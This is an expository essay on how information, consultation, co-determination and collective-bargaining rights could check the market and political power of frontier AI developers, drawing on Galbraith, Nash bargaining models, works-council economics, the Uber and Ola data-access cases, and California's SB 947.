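# Legal rights for people affected by frontier AI companies: information, consultation and collective bargaining as checks on concentrated power

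## Frontier AI companies, the people they affect, and the idea of countervailing power

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question without separate training for each job. Many people encounter them through a deployer, which is an organisation, often an employer, that uses an AI system someone else built. Developers and deployers make decisions that change people's work, income, data, purchases and surroundings, but the people affected (the affected parties) usually have little say in them. Some proposals would give affected parties statutory rights to information and a hearing, and sometimes a veto or a right to bargain as a group. How much these rights could offset the companies' power depends first on what kind of power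 it is.

### Market power and political power

Market power is a company's ability to set prices and terms of access, and to dictate what it pays for its inputs, without losing much business. Political power is its influence over the rules it works under. The two reinforce each other, since profits pay for lobbying and favourable rules protect profits, but a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

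Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, traces the market power to fixed costs. Training and running an advanced model takes specialised chips, data centres, electricity, cooling, engineers and many repeated experiments. Firms that can pay for this themselves, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, start with an advantage. That advantage grows because more computing power produces better models, which attract customers whose money pays for the next generation.

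Vertical integration concentrates power further. The same company may run the cloud service, train the model, build it into office software or a search engine, and collect usage data that improves the next version. A customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one such system would find it expensive to switch. The number of competing models therefore overstates competition. Several of them may run in the same company's cloud, or on chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier.

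Developers can exert political power through lobbying and campaign money, but they also have leverage when they decide where to build. Marciniak notes that a handful of data-centre customers can be large enough to affect the planning of a whole electricity system while remaining free to choose another jurisdiction. A government that wants the investment therefore has a reason to accommodate developers even without being lobbied.

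What Marciniak calls private governance lies somewhere between the two. Terms of service determine which research a user may do with a model, how long the company keeps data and when it suspends an account. They are formally private contracts, but they work much like rules for someone who depends on the service. He sees the greatest risk to people's rights when a service matters to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. On this account, a company's size alone is not a wrong. Rights to information and consultation are relevant to the opacity and the lack of review, but they do little to make a provider easier to replace. The article is a narrative review, so it describes mechanisms and examples but doesn't estimate how much harm concentration does.

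### Who has a contract with the developer

Affected parties differ in their legal position and in what they could withhold. The table shows the usual case for seven groups. Its last column lists rights that a legislature could grant or, in some places, has already granted. A "representative action" is a lawsuit that an authorised body brings on behalf of many consumers.

| Group | Contract with the developer? | What the developer needs from the group | Rights the group might hold |
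|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at deployers | No; their contract is with the employer | Daily use of the product, which keeps the employer paying | Information, consultation, co-determination and collective bargaining, against the employer |
| Workers who label data | Usually none where a contractor hires them | Labelled examples and ratings of model answers | Information and collective bargaining, mostly against the contractor |
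| Developers' own staff | Yes, an employment contract | Scarce technical skill and inside knowledge | Information, consultation and collective bargaining, against the developer |
| Creators and publishers | Usually none; some publishers have signed licences | Text, images and recordings for training | Information about the use of their work; collective licensing |
| Consumers | Yes if they sign up directly, on standard terms | Subscriptions, attention and usage data | Information; representative actions |
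| Business customers | Yes, directly or through a cloud provider | Revenue and a route to more users | Information; fair contract terms; help with switching provider |
| Communities that host data centres | Usually none | Land, electricity, water and permits | Environmental information; consultation before a permit |

Four of the seven groups usually have no contract with the developer. Consumers often have one, but they accept it with a click and cannot negotiate it. Only the developers' staff have both a direct contract and something the company would struggle to replace quickly.

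Most of these people will hold their rights against an employer, a contractor or a planning authority, which is a weakness. An employer remains responsible for how it uses an AI system, but as Marciniak points out, dependence on a proprietary product can limit what the employer, the workers' representatives or a regulator can inspect. Workers may have a right to see how a system scores them and find that the vendor never gave their employer that information.

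Communities are even further removed from frontier AI companies. Marciniak reports that in parts of London where data centres compete for access to the grid, limited electricity capacity has been associated with delays to new housing. People waiting for those homes have no contract with anyone in the supply chain. Public procedure can sometimes make up for the lack of a contract. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a data-centre project at Cerrillos to consider climate effects.

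### Galbraith's thesis

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith named the idea of countervailing power in *American Capitalism* (1952). It is organised power on the weaker side of a relationship that limits the power of the stronger side. In the book's central chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001), he argued that strong customers and strong suppliers had become a new restraint on large firms. Economists had missed this, he thought, because they had always looked for restraint from competitors, such as a second textile mill that would take customers from one that overcharged. By the mid-twentieth century a few large firms dominated many industries and had stopped competing on price, so economists concluded that nothing now held them back.

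Galbraith's clearest case was labour. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. A buyer who disliked the price of steel could go elsewhere or buy none, but a steelworker needed work and normally could not move. Workers therefore had a reason to organise in self-defence, and they also had something to win, because the steel companies were earning monopoly profits that a strong union could share. Galbraith credited the United Steel Workers more to the steel industry's own power than to the union's organisers.

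Galbraith described large retailers in the same terms. A chain store whose orders filled a factory's production schedule could frighten the manufacturer by leaving its intentions unclear. As a last resort, the store could make the goods itself, as Sears did. He called the process self-generating because power on one side creates both the need for power on the other side and the reward for building it.

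Galbraith also listed exceptions, and several of them fit frontier AI companies. Car and oil companies had escaped pressure from strong retailers by controlling distribution all the way to the consumer, much as a developer does when it owns the app, the cloud and the office software. Strong demand also weakens buyers, because a supplier that can sell everything it makes need not give way to any particular customer. A developer with more orders than computing capacity would be in that position. Finally, a group needs some minimum capacity to organise. House builders, who were numerous and small, never acquired it and went on paying high prices for materials. In a note to the reprint, he conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

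### Whether it arises by itself

Early reviewers saw that much depended on the word "self-generating". Meissner (1953), in *John Kenneth Galbraith*, a review for a Danish economics journal, warned that the theory could become a new laissez-faire, in which government leaves groups alone and trusts that their power will balance. He did not think Galbraith believed this. He read Galbraith as expecting countervailing power to work only over long periods, and as giving government a duty to support it by weakening the strong side or strengthening the weak one. Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, published in a Trotskyist journal, was less charitable and read the whole book as an attempt to reassure the defenders of capitalism.

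Meissner's own objection was that power blocs tend to try to take over the government and then suppress whatever counterweight exists. A company with enough influence over legislation can weaken the rights that would check it, so a theory of countervailing power that deals only with prices and wages is incomplete.

In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), the American labour-law scholars Andrias and Sachs address the disproportionate influence of wealthy people over American government. Their proposed remedy is mass-membership organisations, through which people with little money can pool what they have, tell officials what they want and hold them to account. Such organisations have shrunk, and Andrias and Sachs cite the political scientist Theda Skocpol's estimate that membership in the older federated associations fell by sixty per cent between 1974 and 1994. They argue that legal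 rules help determine whether such organisations exist, and that legislatures could therefore write rules to support them, on matters such as funding and protection from retaliation. They propose this for tenants, debtors and benefit recipients as well as workers.

A case Galbraith used to support his view also provides some evidence for theirs. He observed that American agriculture had no significant unions, and explained that farmers lacked power over their labourers and had no monopoly profit to share, so there was little reason to organise. But the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which guaranteed American workers the right to organise and bargain, excluded farm workers, as Andrias and Sachs mention. Fisk (2021), in *The Once and Future Countervailing Power of Labor*, reports that union membership in Hawaii rose steeply after the territory gave agricultural workers a legal right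 to organise. Hawaii had a plantation economy, so employers there presumably did have power worth countering, which is consistent with Galbraith's explanation. But even workers with a reason to organise may have needed a legal right to do so before they could form large unions.

The national figures also support this. Fisk cites a rise in union membership from 5.8 million in 1937, when the Supreme Court upheld the Act, to 14.6 million in 1947, and a rise in the share of non-farm employment covered by unions from 11.8 per cent in 1933 to 31.8 per cent in 1947. The Act cannot be credited with all of this growth, because the decade included a war that made labour scarce, and Galbraith himself held that scarce labour strengthens workers whether or not they are organised.

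Andrias and Sachs admit that their proposals would be hard to enact and that they have no measure of when an organisation has become strong enough. Their observation that organising tends to succeed among people who already share an identity and know one another matters more for frontier AI. Colleagues in an office and neighbours of a building site have these ties, but most consumers of a chatbot do not, nor do most of the millions of people whose writing was used to train it. They may never use a right that depends on members attending meetings, and an existing body would have to act for them.

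Fisk, who sympathises with the project, warns that in labour history, legal protection came with legal control over what unions could do. American labour law typically limited the bargaining unit to a single location of a single enterprise, and hostile interpretations made secondary boycotts harder. In these boycotts, workers put pressure on a company other than their own employer, which she considers necessary for exerting power along a supply chain. Most of the people in the table above would need to apply this kind of pressure, because the company that made the decision is not the one they have a contract with.

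### Who gets the gains

Galbraith argued that if the weaker side organised, it would get a share of the gains from its opponent's market power (quoted in Vance, 1954). That leaves open whether anyone else would be better off. The concept was controversial from the start. The economist George Stigler published a critique in 1954, and Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, sets out a modern version of the objection for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition.

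In Alexander's example, many manufacturers who all buy a necessary input from one monopolist form a buying group. Two monopolists now face each other, and both do best if the final price stays high and they divide the profit. They can do this without an agreement, so American antitrust law does not forbid it. Alexander cites research on health insurance in which concentrated insurers paid hospitals less while patients' premiums went up. She also cites a 2019 study by Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti, who concluded that mergers between intermediaries lower consumer prices only when several conditions hold at once, including a highly competitive downstream market, and that few markets were likely to meet them all.

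Snyder (2008) is more tentative in *Countervailing Power*, a dictionary entry. He reports that some models imply stronger buyers can raise consumer prices, but that there is no single accepted model of bargaining between two powerful sides. He also mentions studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services in which large buyers obtained discounts only where suppliers competed with one another. Galbraith made a similar point in a footnote, writing that a strong buyer does well when it can play one seller off against another. If this carries over to AI, organised customers will get little from a lone frontier developer and rather more from three or four, so countervailing power would complement competition more than replace it.

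The strength of the objection depends on who holds the right. Alexander treats labour unions and farm cooperatives as a separate case. Their exemption from antitrust law reflects a decision to put the living standards of workers and family farms ahead of competition in those markets. A worker who wins a raise also has no customer to pass it on to, though consumers may end up paying for part of it. Her objection is to intermediaries, and she gives news organisations as an example. If a group of publishers obtains licence fees from an AI developer, the publishers gain, but the right may not ensure that journalists receive any of the money.

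### Four rights, from weakest to strongest

The rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining differ in how far they limit the stronger side. An employer might, for example, plan to introduce algorithmic management, software that assigns, monitors or assesses work, or rewards or disciplines workers.

- Under an *information right*, workers or their representatives can demand specified facts, such as what data the software collects. The employer may then proceed as planned.
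- Under a *consultation right*, the employer must hear them before it decides, and may still proceed.
- Under *co-determination*, the employer needs the agreement of the workers' representatives or, failing that, a ruling from a body that settles the dispute. The representatives often sit on a works council, which a company's employees elect and which holds its powers by statute.
- Under *collective bargaining*, one representative negotiates for many workers with the aim of a binding agreement, which can cover pay and job security as well as the software.

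The ranking of the two strongest rights, co-determination and collective bargaining, is only approximate. Co-determination guarantees workers a share in decisions on a limited list of subjects. Collective bargaining can cover many more subjects, but an employer with a duty to negotiate usually has no duty to agree, so the outcome depends on how much each side stands to lose. The weaker rights also support the stronger ones, because people need information about a system to bargain sensibly over it.

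Marciniak finds a basis for these rights in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Articles 27, 28 and 31 cover information and consultation, collective bargaining, and fair working conditions. The Charter binds the Union's own bodies, and national governments when they carry out Union law, so a worker cannot count on invoking it directly against a company and needs more specific legislation.

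Competition law and safety regulation leave enforcement mainly to public authorities, which decide whether to investigate a merger or a dangerous model. The four rights let the people affected, or their representatives, act even when an agency will not, provided they have the money and organisation to do so.

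## How a legal right changes the terms of a bargain

A legal right often changes what people can get by negotiating, but it rarely dictates what they will be paid or how a company must use its software. It can change the bargain even if nobody ever invokes it. Bargaining theory offers a way to estimate how much difference a particular right makes, starting from each side's fallback, which is what that side gets if the two never agree.

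### The Nash formula

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution to a two-sided bargain in 1950. When both sides care only about money, a group negotiating with a company gets:

> group's payoff = g + b × (V − g − c)

V is the joint value the two sides would have if they agreed. The group's fallback is g and the company's is c. The group's bargaining strength is b, a number between 0 and 1.

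The two sides first set aside enough to match their fallbacks. They then divide the remainder, which economists call the surplus, and the group takes the fraction b. Suppose the group would have 2 without a deal, the company would have 4, and a deal would give them 10 between them. The surplus is 4, so with b at one half the group ends up with 4 and the company with 6. (Formally, this is the split that maximises the group's gain over its fallback, raised to the power b, times the company's gain over its own, raised to the power 1 − b.)

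Real negotiators don't maximise that product, but Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, gave a reason why the formula might still describe them. They modelled two parties who take turns making offers. In one model the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might collapse. As those pressures become very small, the outcome in both models approaches Nash's solution.

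The strength b covers whatever makes one side more willing to wait than the other. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, lists patience and tolerance of risk, and notes that poverty makes people less patient. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, as can a firm with a full warehouse. Muthoo mentions that the Thatcher government had the British Coal Board stockpile a year's coal before facing the miners. A freelance illustrator with rent to pay will usually be in more of a hurry than a frontier developer, although a developer racing a rival to release a model may be less patient than its wealth suggests.

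Each kind of right mainly changes one or two terms of the formula.

| Right | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Information | V | Fewer strikes and failed talks happen because the group misjudged what the company could afford |
| Consultation | V, and slightly c | Workers may know how to improve the plan; the company must wait before acting alone |
| Co-determination | c | Without agreement, the company keeps its old system or accepts an arbitrator's ruling |
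| Collective bargaining | c | Without agreement, the company loses the whole group and not just one replaceable member |
| Suspension of use | c | Without agreement, the company must stop using the disputed data or software |
| Minimum wage or other guaranteed terms | g | Members of the group keep these terms whether or not they reach a deal |

A union that can't see a firm's revenue (the first row) doesn't know whether a low offer is a bluff or all the firm can afford. Muthoo treats a strike partly as a way to find out, because a firm that is doing well loses more from a stoppage and so has more reason to avoid one by offering higher pay. If the union can read the accounts, it can learn the same thing without the lost production. Information may also raise the union's share, since its negotiators will no longer accept a poor offer out of ignorance.

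One group's rights can also affect another group's fallback. *The Impact of Unions on Non-union Wage Setting* (Green, Sand and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which non-union workers bargain for higher pay partly by pointing to the union jobs they might take instead.

### An invented example with one hundred publishers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on the archives of one hundred publishers. All the numbers here are invented. The archives of n publishers are worth 100 × (1 − 0.95^n) million dollars to the developer, so the first archive is worth 5 million and each further one adds five per cent less than the one before. All hundred are worth 99.4 million. The publishers have no other use for the archives, so their fallback is zero. The value of b is one half.

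The numbers are made up, but the shape of the curve is realistic. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a single work in a very large training set often adds almost nothing to the value of the whole.

If each publisher bargains alone, the developer can treat it as the last to sign. When the developer already has the other 99 archives, the hundredth adds about 31,000 dollars. The publisher gets half of that, roughly 16,000 dollars. Every publisher is in the same position, so together they collect about 1.6 million dollars.

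If one representative bargains for all 100 publishers, a breakdown leaves the developer with no archives. The surplus is then the full 99.4 million, and the publishers get 49.7 million, or nearly half a million each. They earn about thirty times as much as before for the same archives, because the developer can no longer turn one publisher down and rely on the other 99.

The gain depends heavily on how many publishers join. If ten sign separately first, the developer already has archives worth 40 million, and the remaining ninety can get only 29.6 million between them. If fifty sign separately, the other fifty get about 3.6 million. When publishers can replace one another, a group with half of them has much less than half the bargaining power, which is a reason for legislators to consider how many publishers a statute covers.

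Joint bargaining also helps the publishers because their archives are substitutes. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled two groups of workers who face one firm and choose whether to organise jointly. The groups organise jointly if the firm can substitute one for the other, and separately if it needs both. The Nash formula shows why. If two archives are worth 10 million together and nothing apart, each owner can block the whole 10 million by refusing a deal. Each would therefore claim 5 million if they bargained separately, but a joint representative would get only 5 million for the pair. A publisher with an archive that nobody can replace may therefore do better outside the group.

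The example so far has assumed that the developer has no alternative to a deal. In practice, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, public collections such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages, hold down the price of commercial data. Developers can also use extra computing power to make some synthetic data, although it doesn't fully replace varied real-world material, and how readily one can substitute for the other is still unknown. If such substitutes would bring the developer 80 million without a deal, the surplus shrinks to 19.4 million and the organised publishers get 9.7 million.

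*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods for estimating what each piece of data contributes to a model would help publishers and AI companies compare offers, but that publishers may still have little power if the industry can do without licences.

A right that makes disagreement more expensive for the developer does help. Suppose the publishers can get the use of disputed material suspended, which would cost the developer 20 million if there were no deal. The developer's fallback drops from 80 million to 60 million, and the publishers' payoff rises from 9.7 million to 19.7 million. The publishers gain half the cost of a suspension, even though none takes place. The developer loses the same amount that they gain, so this right transfers money without increasing the total.

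These figures apply if the developer would have the 80 million should talks collapse for reasons outside its control, or would earn it at the same rate while they dragged on. Muthoo treats an alternative differently if a party can have it only by walking away for good. A seller who could get £60,000 for a house from one buyer gains nothing from a rival offer of £59,000, because her threat to take it isn't credible. An offer of £65,000 does help, but the first buyer only has to match it. By that analysis, the developer in the example would receive exactly its 80 million and the publishers the remaining 19.4 million, twice the earlier figure. The right to suspend use would raise the publishers' share to 39.4 million. Cutting the developer's alternative below 49.7 million would gain them nothing more, because the developer would already prefer an even split to leaving. A legislature would therefore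 need to know what kind of alternative a company has, as well as how good it is.

### Why a firm grants too little power and workers want too much

The example treats the joint value as fixed. *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (Freeman and Lazear, 1995) examines what happens when a right also changes that value. The councils it studies cannot call strikes or negotiate wages, but many European countries give them legal rights to information and consultation, and Germany adds co-determination on some subjects.

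Their case for information starts from workers' mistrust of managers. Suppose workers prefer a normal pace but would rather work fast than lose their jobs. The firm survives a good year at either pace, but it survives a bad year only if they work fast. Managers would like fast work every year, so they have a reason to say that every year is bad, and workers have a reason to ignore them. If good years are common enough, the workers will insist on the normal pace and the firm will close in a bad year, which is worse for everyone than working fast.

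Let N, F and L be what a normal pace, a fast pace and leaving the firm are worth to a worker. Workers who cannot see the accounts hold out for the normal pace whenever the probability of a good year exceeds (F − L) / (N − L). With values of 10, 6 and 2, the threshold is one half. Better jobs elsewhere raise L and lower the threshold, so workers with good alternatives hold out even when a good year is less likely. If a council can check the accounts, workers no longer have to guess whether the year is good. A manager told Freeman's interviewers that councils were "more credible than management" when the news was bad.

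The firm could open its books voluntarily, but if it opened them only in bad years, the workers would know that every other year was good. The firm would then lose the chance to get fast work in good years as well as bad ones. Freeman and Lazear conclude that firms disclose less often than would be best for the two sides combined, because part of the benefit goes to the workers.

Managers also need information from workers, who may hide what they know if they expect managers to use it against them, for instance by cutting piece rates after someone finds a quicker method. An employee who has worked out how to do half her job with a chatbot has a similar reason to keep quiet. Workers can share such knowledge more safely if they have some control over how the firm uses it.

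In their model, consultation is worthwhile when each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't and when delay does little harm. They compare it to a huddle in American football, which uses up time but may produce a better play. One attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success is slightly more likely to produce a success than two hurried attempts with a 29 per cent chance each. The huddle is a waste if it uses up the time for many attempts, or if the players would have guessed right without it. In one company they describe, management asked the council to find the savings needed to keep an engineering facility open, and the workers successfully carried out schemes that managers had thought infeasible.

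These benefits increase the total gain as a council becomes stronger. Beyond some point the total falls, because managers lose too much control over decisions. The workers' share of the total rises throughout. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Council's power | Total gain | Workers' share | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Weak | 112 | 15% | 16.8 | 95.2 |
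| Moderate | 120 | 25% | 30 | 90 |
| Strong | 110 | 40% | 44 | 66 |
| Very strong | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |

The firm would choose a weak council and the workers a strong one, while the moderate council produces the largest total. Freeman and Lazear prove that this holds generally. Call the council's power x, the total R(x) and the workers' share t(x). The firm maximises (1 − t)R, which it does where the slope of R equals t′R / (1 − t), with t′ being the rate at which the workers' share rises. This slope is positive, so the firm would stop increasing the council's power while the total is still growing. The workers maximise tR, so they choose a level of power at which the total is already falling.

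Fixed costs make the firm's choice worse. If elections, meetings and time away from work cost 8 regardless of the council's power, the firm would get 88.4 with a weak council and 90 with none. It would therefore set up none, even though a moderate council would still raise the total from 100 to 112.

In the 1920s many American companies voluntarily set up councils or shop committees, which at their peak covered about a tenth of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities. Most abandoned them within the following decade. Workers complained that the councils had no real power, and when business worsened, many firms withdrew what little they had granted and cut wages unilaterally. This history fits the model, but the Depression and the growth of unions would have strained the councils anyway.

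This economic argument supports both making councils compulsory and limiting their powers. A legislature that knew the curve could choose the best point directly. Freeman and Lazear suggest that a legislature without that knowledge aim somewhere between what the two sides want. They also think councils work better where industry-wide agreements settle most pay, because councils then have less opportunity to use their powers to increase the workers' share. Even in Germany, managers described councils that traded away their legal say over holiday dates for extra wages or benefits.

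The argument has a weak point, acknowledged in a footnote. If workers and the firm could bargain freely over money as well as power, they ought to agree on the moderate council and share the gains. In the table, the workers gain 13.2 and the firm loses 5.2 when a weak council is replaced by a moderate one, so both would be better off if the workers accepted 6 less in pay. The case for a mandate depends on something preventing that trade. For example, the firm might doubt that a stronger council would leave the pay cut in place, and workers might doubt that the firm would respect the council's powers once it had cut their pay.

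### The hold-up objection

Freeman and Lazear attribute the falling part of their curve to managers' loss of control. Many economists would add the hold-up problem, in which a company invests less if others can claim part of the return after it has paid the cost.

Suppose a developer can spend 60 million on a model that will bring in 100 million. Once it has spent the money, a group with equal bargaining strength acquires the power to stop the model being used, and the model has no other use. The surplus to be divided is now 100 million, because the 60 million can't be recovered. The developer gets half and loses 10 million on the project. If it foresees this, it won't build the model, and the group will get nothing. If the two sides had reached a binding agreement before the spending, they would have divided the net gain of 40 million and the project would have gone ahead.

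The objection is therefore strongest when the right arises after the investment and nobody could have settled its terms in advance. It is weaker if the company can use the asset elsewhere. If the developer could earn 70 million from the model without the group's consent, it would get 85 million after negotiating and still make a profit of 25 million. A fixed fee known in advance may stop a marginal project but won't make a profitable one smaller, whereas a share of all revenue reduces the return on every additional million spent. A company earning monopoly profits can give up some of them and still find the investment worthwhile, as Galbraith assumed of the steel companies.

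By these tests, a creators' right that takes effect before training threatens investment less than one that lets creators shut down a finished model. A community that can object to a data centre before construction has less hold-up power than one that can cut off its water afterwards. Workers at a single deployer pose little risk to a developer's investment, because the developer can sell the same model to thousands of other customers. They may, however, deter their own employer from spending heavily on adapting the model.

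People on the weaker side invest too, and they will invest less if a company can take the returns. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) describes how weak bargaining leads to one-off buy-outs, after which the people who produced the data have no financial reason to maintain its quality or keep records of consent. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, worry that writers and researchers will produce less new information if its price falls towards the cost of copying it. Employees face the same problem when they learn skills useful only to their current firm, and Freeman and Lazear expect greater job security to make them more willing to learn. Hold-up is therefore an argument against giving either side nearly all of the return, and it doesn't show that developers'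 investment always deserves priority.

### Enforcement, politics and disagreement within the group

The formula takes the law as given and assumes that it works. In the publishers' example, the right to suspend use raised their payoff by 10 million because using it would certainly have cost the developer 20 million. If the developer thinks a court has only a one-in-four chance of ordering the suspension, the expected cost falls to 5 million and the publishers' gain falls to 2.5 million. Delay also reduces the gain when the group cannot afford to wait.

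The developer also has a reason to change the law, because repealing the right would be worth up to 10 million to it, every year if the bargain recurs annually. That sum roughly measures the incentive behind Meissner's fear about power blocs and government. The publishers have as much at stake in total, but they must persuade a hundred members to pay for lobbying. Freeman and Lazear leave open whether politics would produce better rules than the two sides would reach themselves. The models also don't explain where bargaining strength comes from, or what happens if automation makes the group easier to replace. *Market Design for AI* (2026), which applies Nash bargaining to an intermediary that sells data for all creators, treats bargaining strength as a number set outside the model.

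Treating the group as one person is a further simplification. Freeman and Lazear calculate that if 60 per cent of workers prefer one answer to a yes-or-no question, a council of five workers drawn at random will have a majority for the other answer nearly a third of the time. Representatives may also have interests of their own. Union leaders could oppose a council that would benefit workers if it reduced the leaders' importance, so Freeman and Lazear warn against assuming that unions speak for all workers on this subject. The publishers would likewise have to agree how to split their 49.7 million before they negotiated, because the formula gives only the total. Small publishers might want equal shares and large ones payment by volume, and if ten of them left over the dispute and signed separately, the other ninety would be back to 29.6 million.

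## Rights to information

A right to information has an effect only if a company discloses something in a form the recipient understands, the recipient can act on it, and the company changes its conduct because of what the recipient did or might do.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works only when the facts fit into decisions people are already making and the company responds to those decisions. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door meets both conditions, because diners who see a poor grade can eat elsewhere and the owner responds to the lost business. A worker who learns that software has given her a poor score usually can't change jobs as easily, and a publisher can't take back an archive that a developer has already copied. They have to complain, sue, organise or find a journalist.

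The effect of a right to information depends on who receives the information. An individual worker can spot a mistake in her own file but can't tell whether many colleagues have the same one. A works council can find that out and has some standing to raise it with management. Journalists, researchers and voters can put pressure on companies that neither the worker nor the council deals with, though they usually get the least detail.

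### Drivers who asked Uber and Ola for their data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. If a company makes a significant decision about someone purely by automated means, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used these rights in three cases that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in one case Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. It adds that the Ola drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and to learn how the company allocated journeys. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, brought the appeals in support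 of members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in the drivers' favor. It found that several of the companies' practices, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating accounts, were automated decisions in the legal sense. According to WageIndicator's summary, the court held that drivers must receive enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

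In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling in a case about two dismissed drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day. Another year of non-compliance would cost about €1.5 million. That is a large sum for a case about two drivers, but Uber could afford it, and it may be small compared with the value of keeping a fraud-detection or pricing system private. The rulings gave drivers information they could use to contest a dismissal, but did not require Uber to pay drivers more or allocate rides differently.

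These cases also depended on an organisation that knew which data to request. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre warns that workers may still see too little of a platform's data processing to know what to ask for. The drivers used a privacy right in a labour dispute, which is possible only while the law doesn't restrict the purpose of a request. EU proposals to narrow access requests could therefore affect dismissed workers as much as people worried about their privacy.

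Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The person affected can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the GDPR, an employer can argue that no explanation is due because a manager made the final choice, but Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. Only someone who has already suffered an adverse decision can use the right, and it depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which do not apply yet.

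### California's notice to dismissed employees

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that assists or replaces human judgement about people. An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on such a system. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result, for example from personnel files or interviews with witnesses.

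National Law Review gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the output against her.

At the end of this process, when the employer announces the decision, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also name a person to contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of her data that the system used.

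Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. National Law Review identifies three main differences.

| | Bill vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Almost all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluation, promotion and job assignment | Discipline and termination |
| People | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Before use, in most cases | When the employer announces the decision |

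The second row does not cover people such as the drivers in the Amsterdam cases whenever a platform can lawfully treat them as contractors. Under the third, a Californian employee learns about the system when she has already lost her job.

Legislators also narrowed the 2026 bill before passing it. It originally banned tools designed to predict employees' future behaviour, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). The signed version forbids employers from penalising workers based on a prediction that they will exercise their legal rights. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced workers' right to a copy of the last twelve months of their data with a right to a description of it. They also removed workers' right to sue, so the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor must bring the case.

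A copy of the data is more useful than a description to someone who suspects an error. If the software recorded six absences and the employee was present on two of those days, a copy showing the dates would let her prove the mistake. An employer could describe the same data as "attendance records for the past year". A court might find that too vague to be meaningful, but the employee can't bring the question to court herself.

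Another weakness is that the Act doesn't define "primarily". An employer that decides it relied mainly on a manager's judgement need not send a notice. If the Labor Commissioner shows that the employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This shift in the burden of proof is useful, but an employee who received no notice may never suspect that the employer used such a system, and so may not complain. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages and order the employer to stop violating the Act.

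Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, called the signed bills a success against "a massive corporate lobbying campaign" in a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). She has an interest in saying so, but the changes to SB 947 fit Meissner's worry that strong companies will use politics to weaken the rights that would check them, even if lobbying was only one reason for the cuts.

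The Act does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets the terms of work and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union could therefore give up the statutory notice in return for stronger rules, such as notice before a system comes into use, though a weak union might accept too little in return.

### What workers' representatives can find out

Since 2021, Spain has required employers to inform works councils about algorithms and AI systems that affect working conditions, hiring or continued employment. The employer must disclose the parameters, rules and instructions on which a system bases its decisions. The rule comes from a law about delivery riders, but it applies in every industry.

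A council can use this information in ways that an individual can't. Suppose a warehouse ranks its staff by speed, errors and absences. Someone with a low rank could request her own data and still not know whether the software counts sick leave as absence for everyone. The council can ask how the software treats sick leave and raise the rule with management before the next round of dismissals.

The Spanish wording suits a scoring formula better than it suits a large language model, which has billions of numerical parameters that would mean nothing to a works council. The word "instructions" is more useful here. If an employer tells a chatbot to rank job applicants and to mark down gaps in employment, the council would learn a lot from that text. The rule gives the council no veto, however, and it sets no fixed period of notice before a system goes live. (The EU's Platform Work Directive adds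 more specific duties for platforms.)

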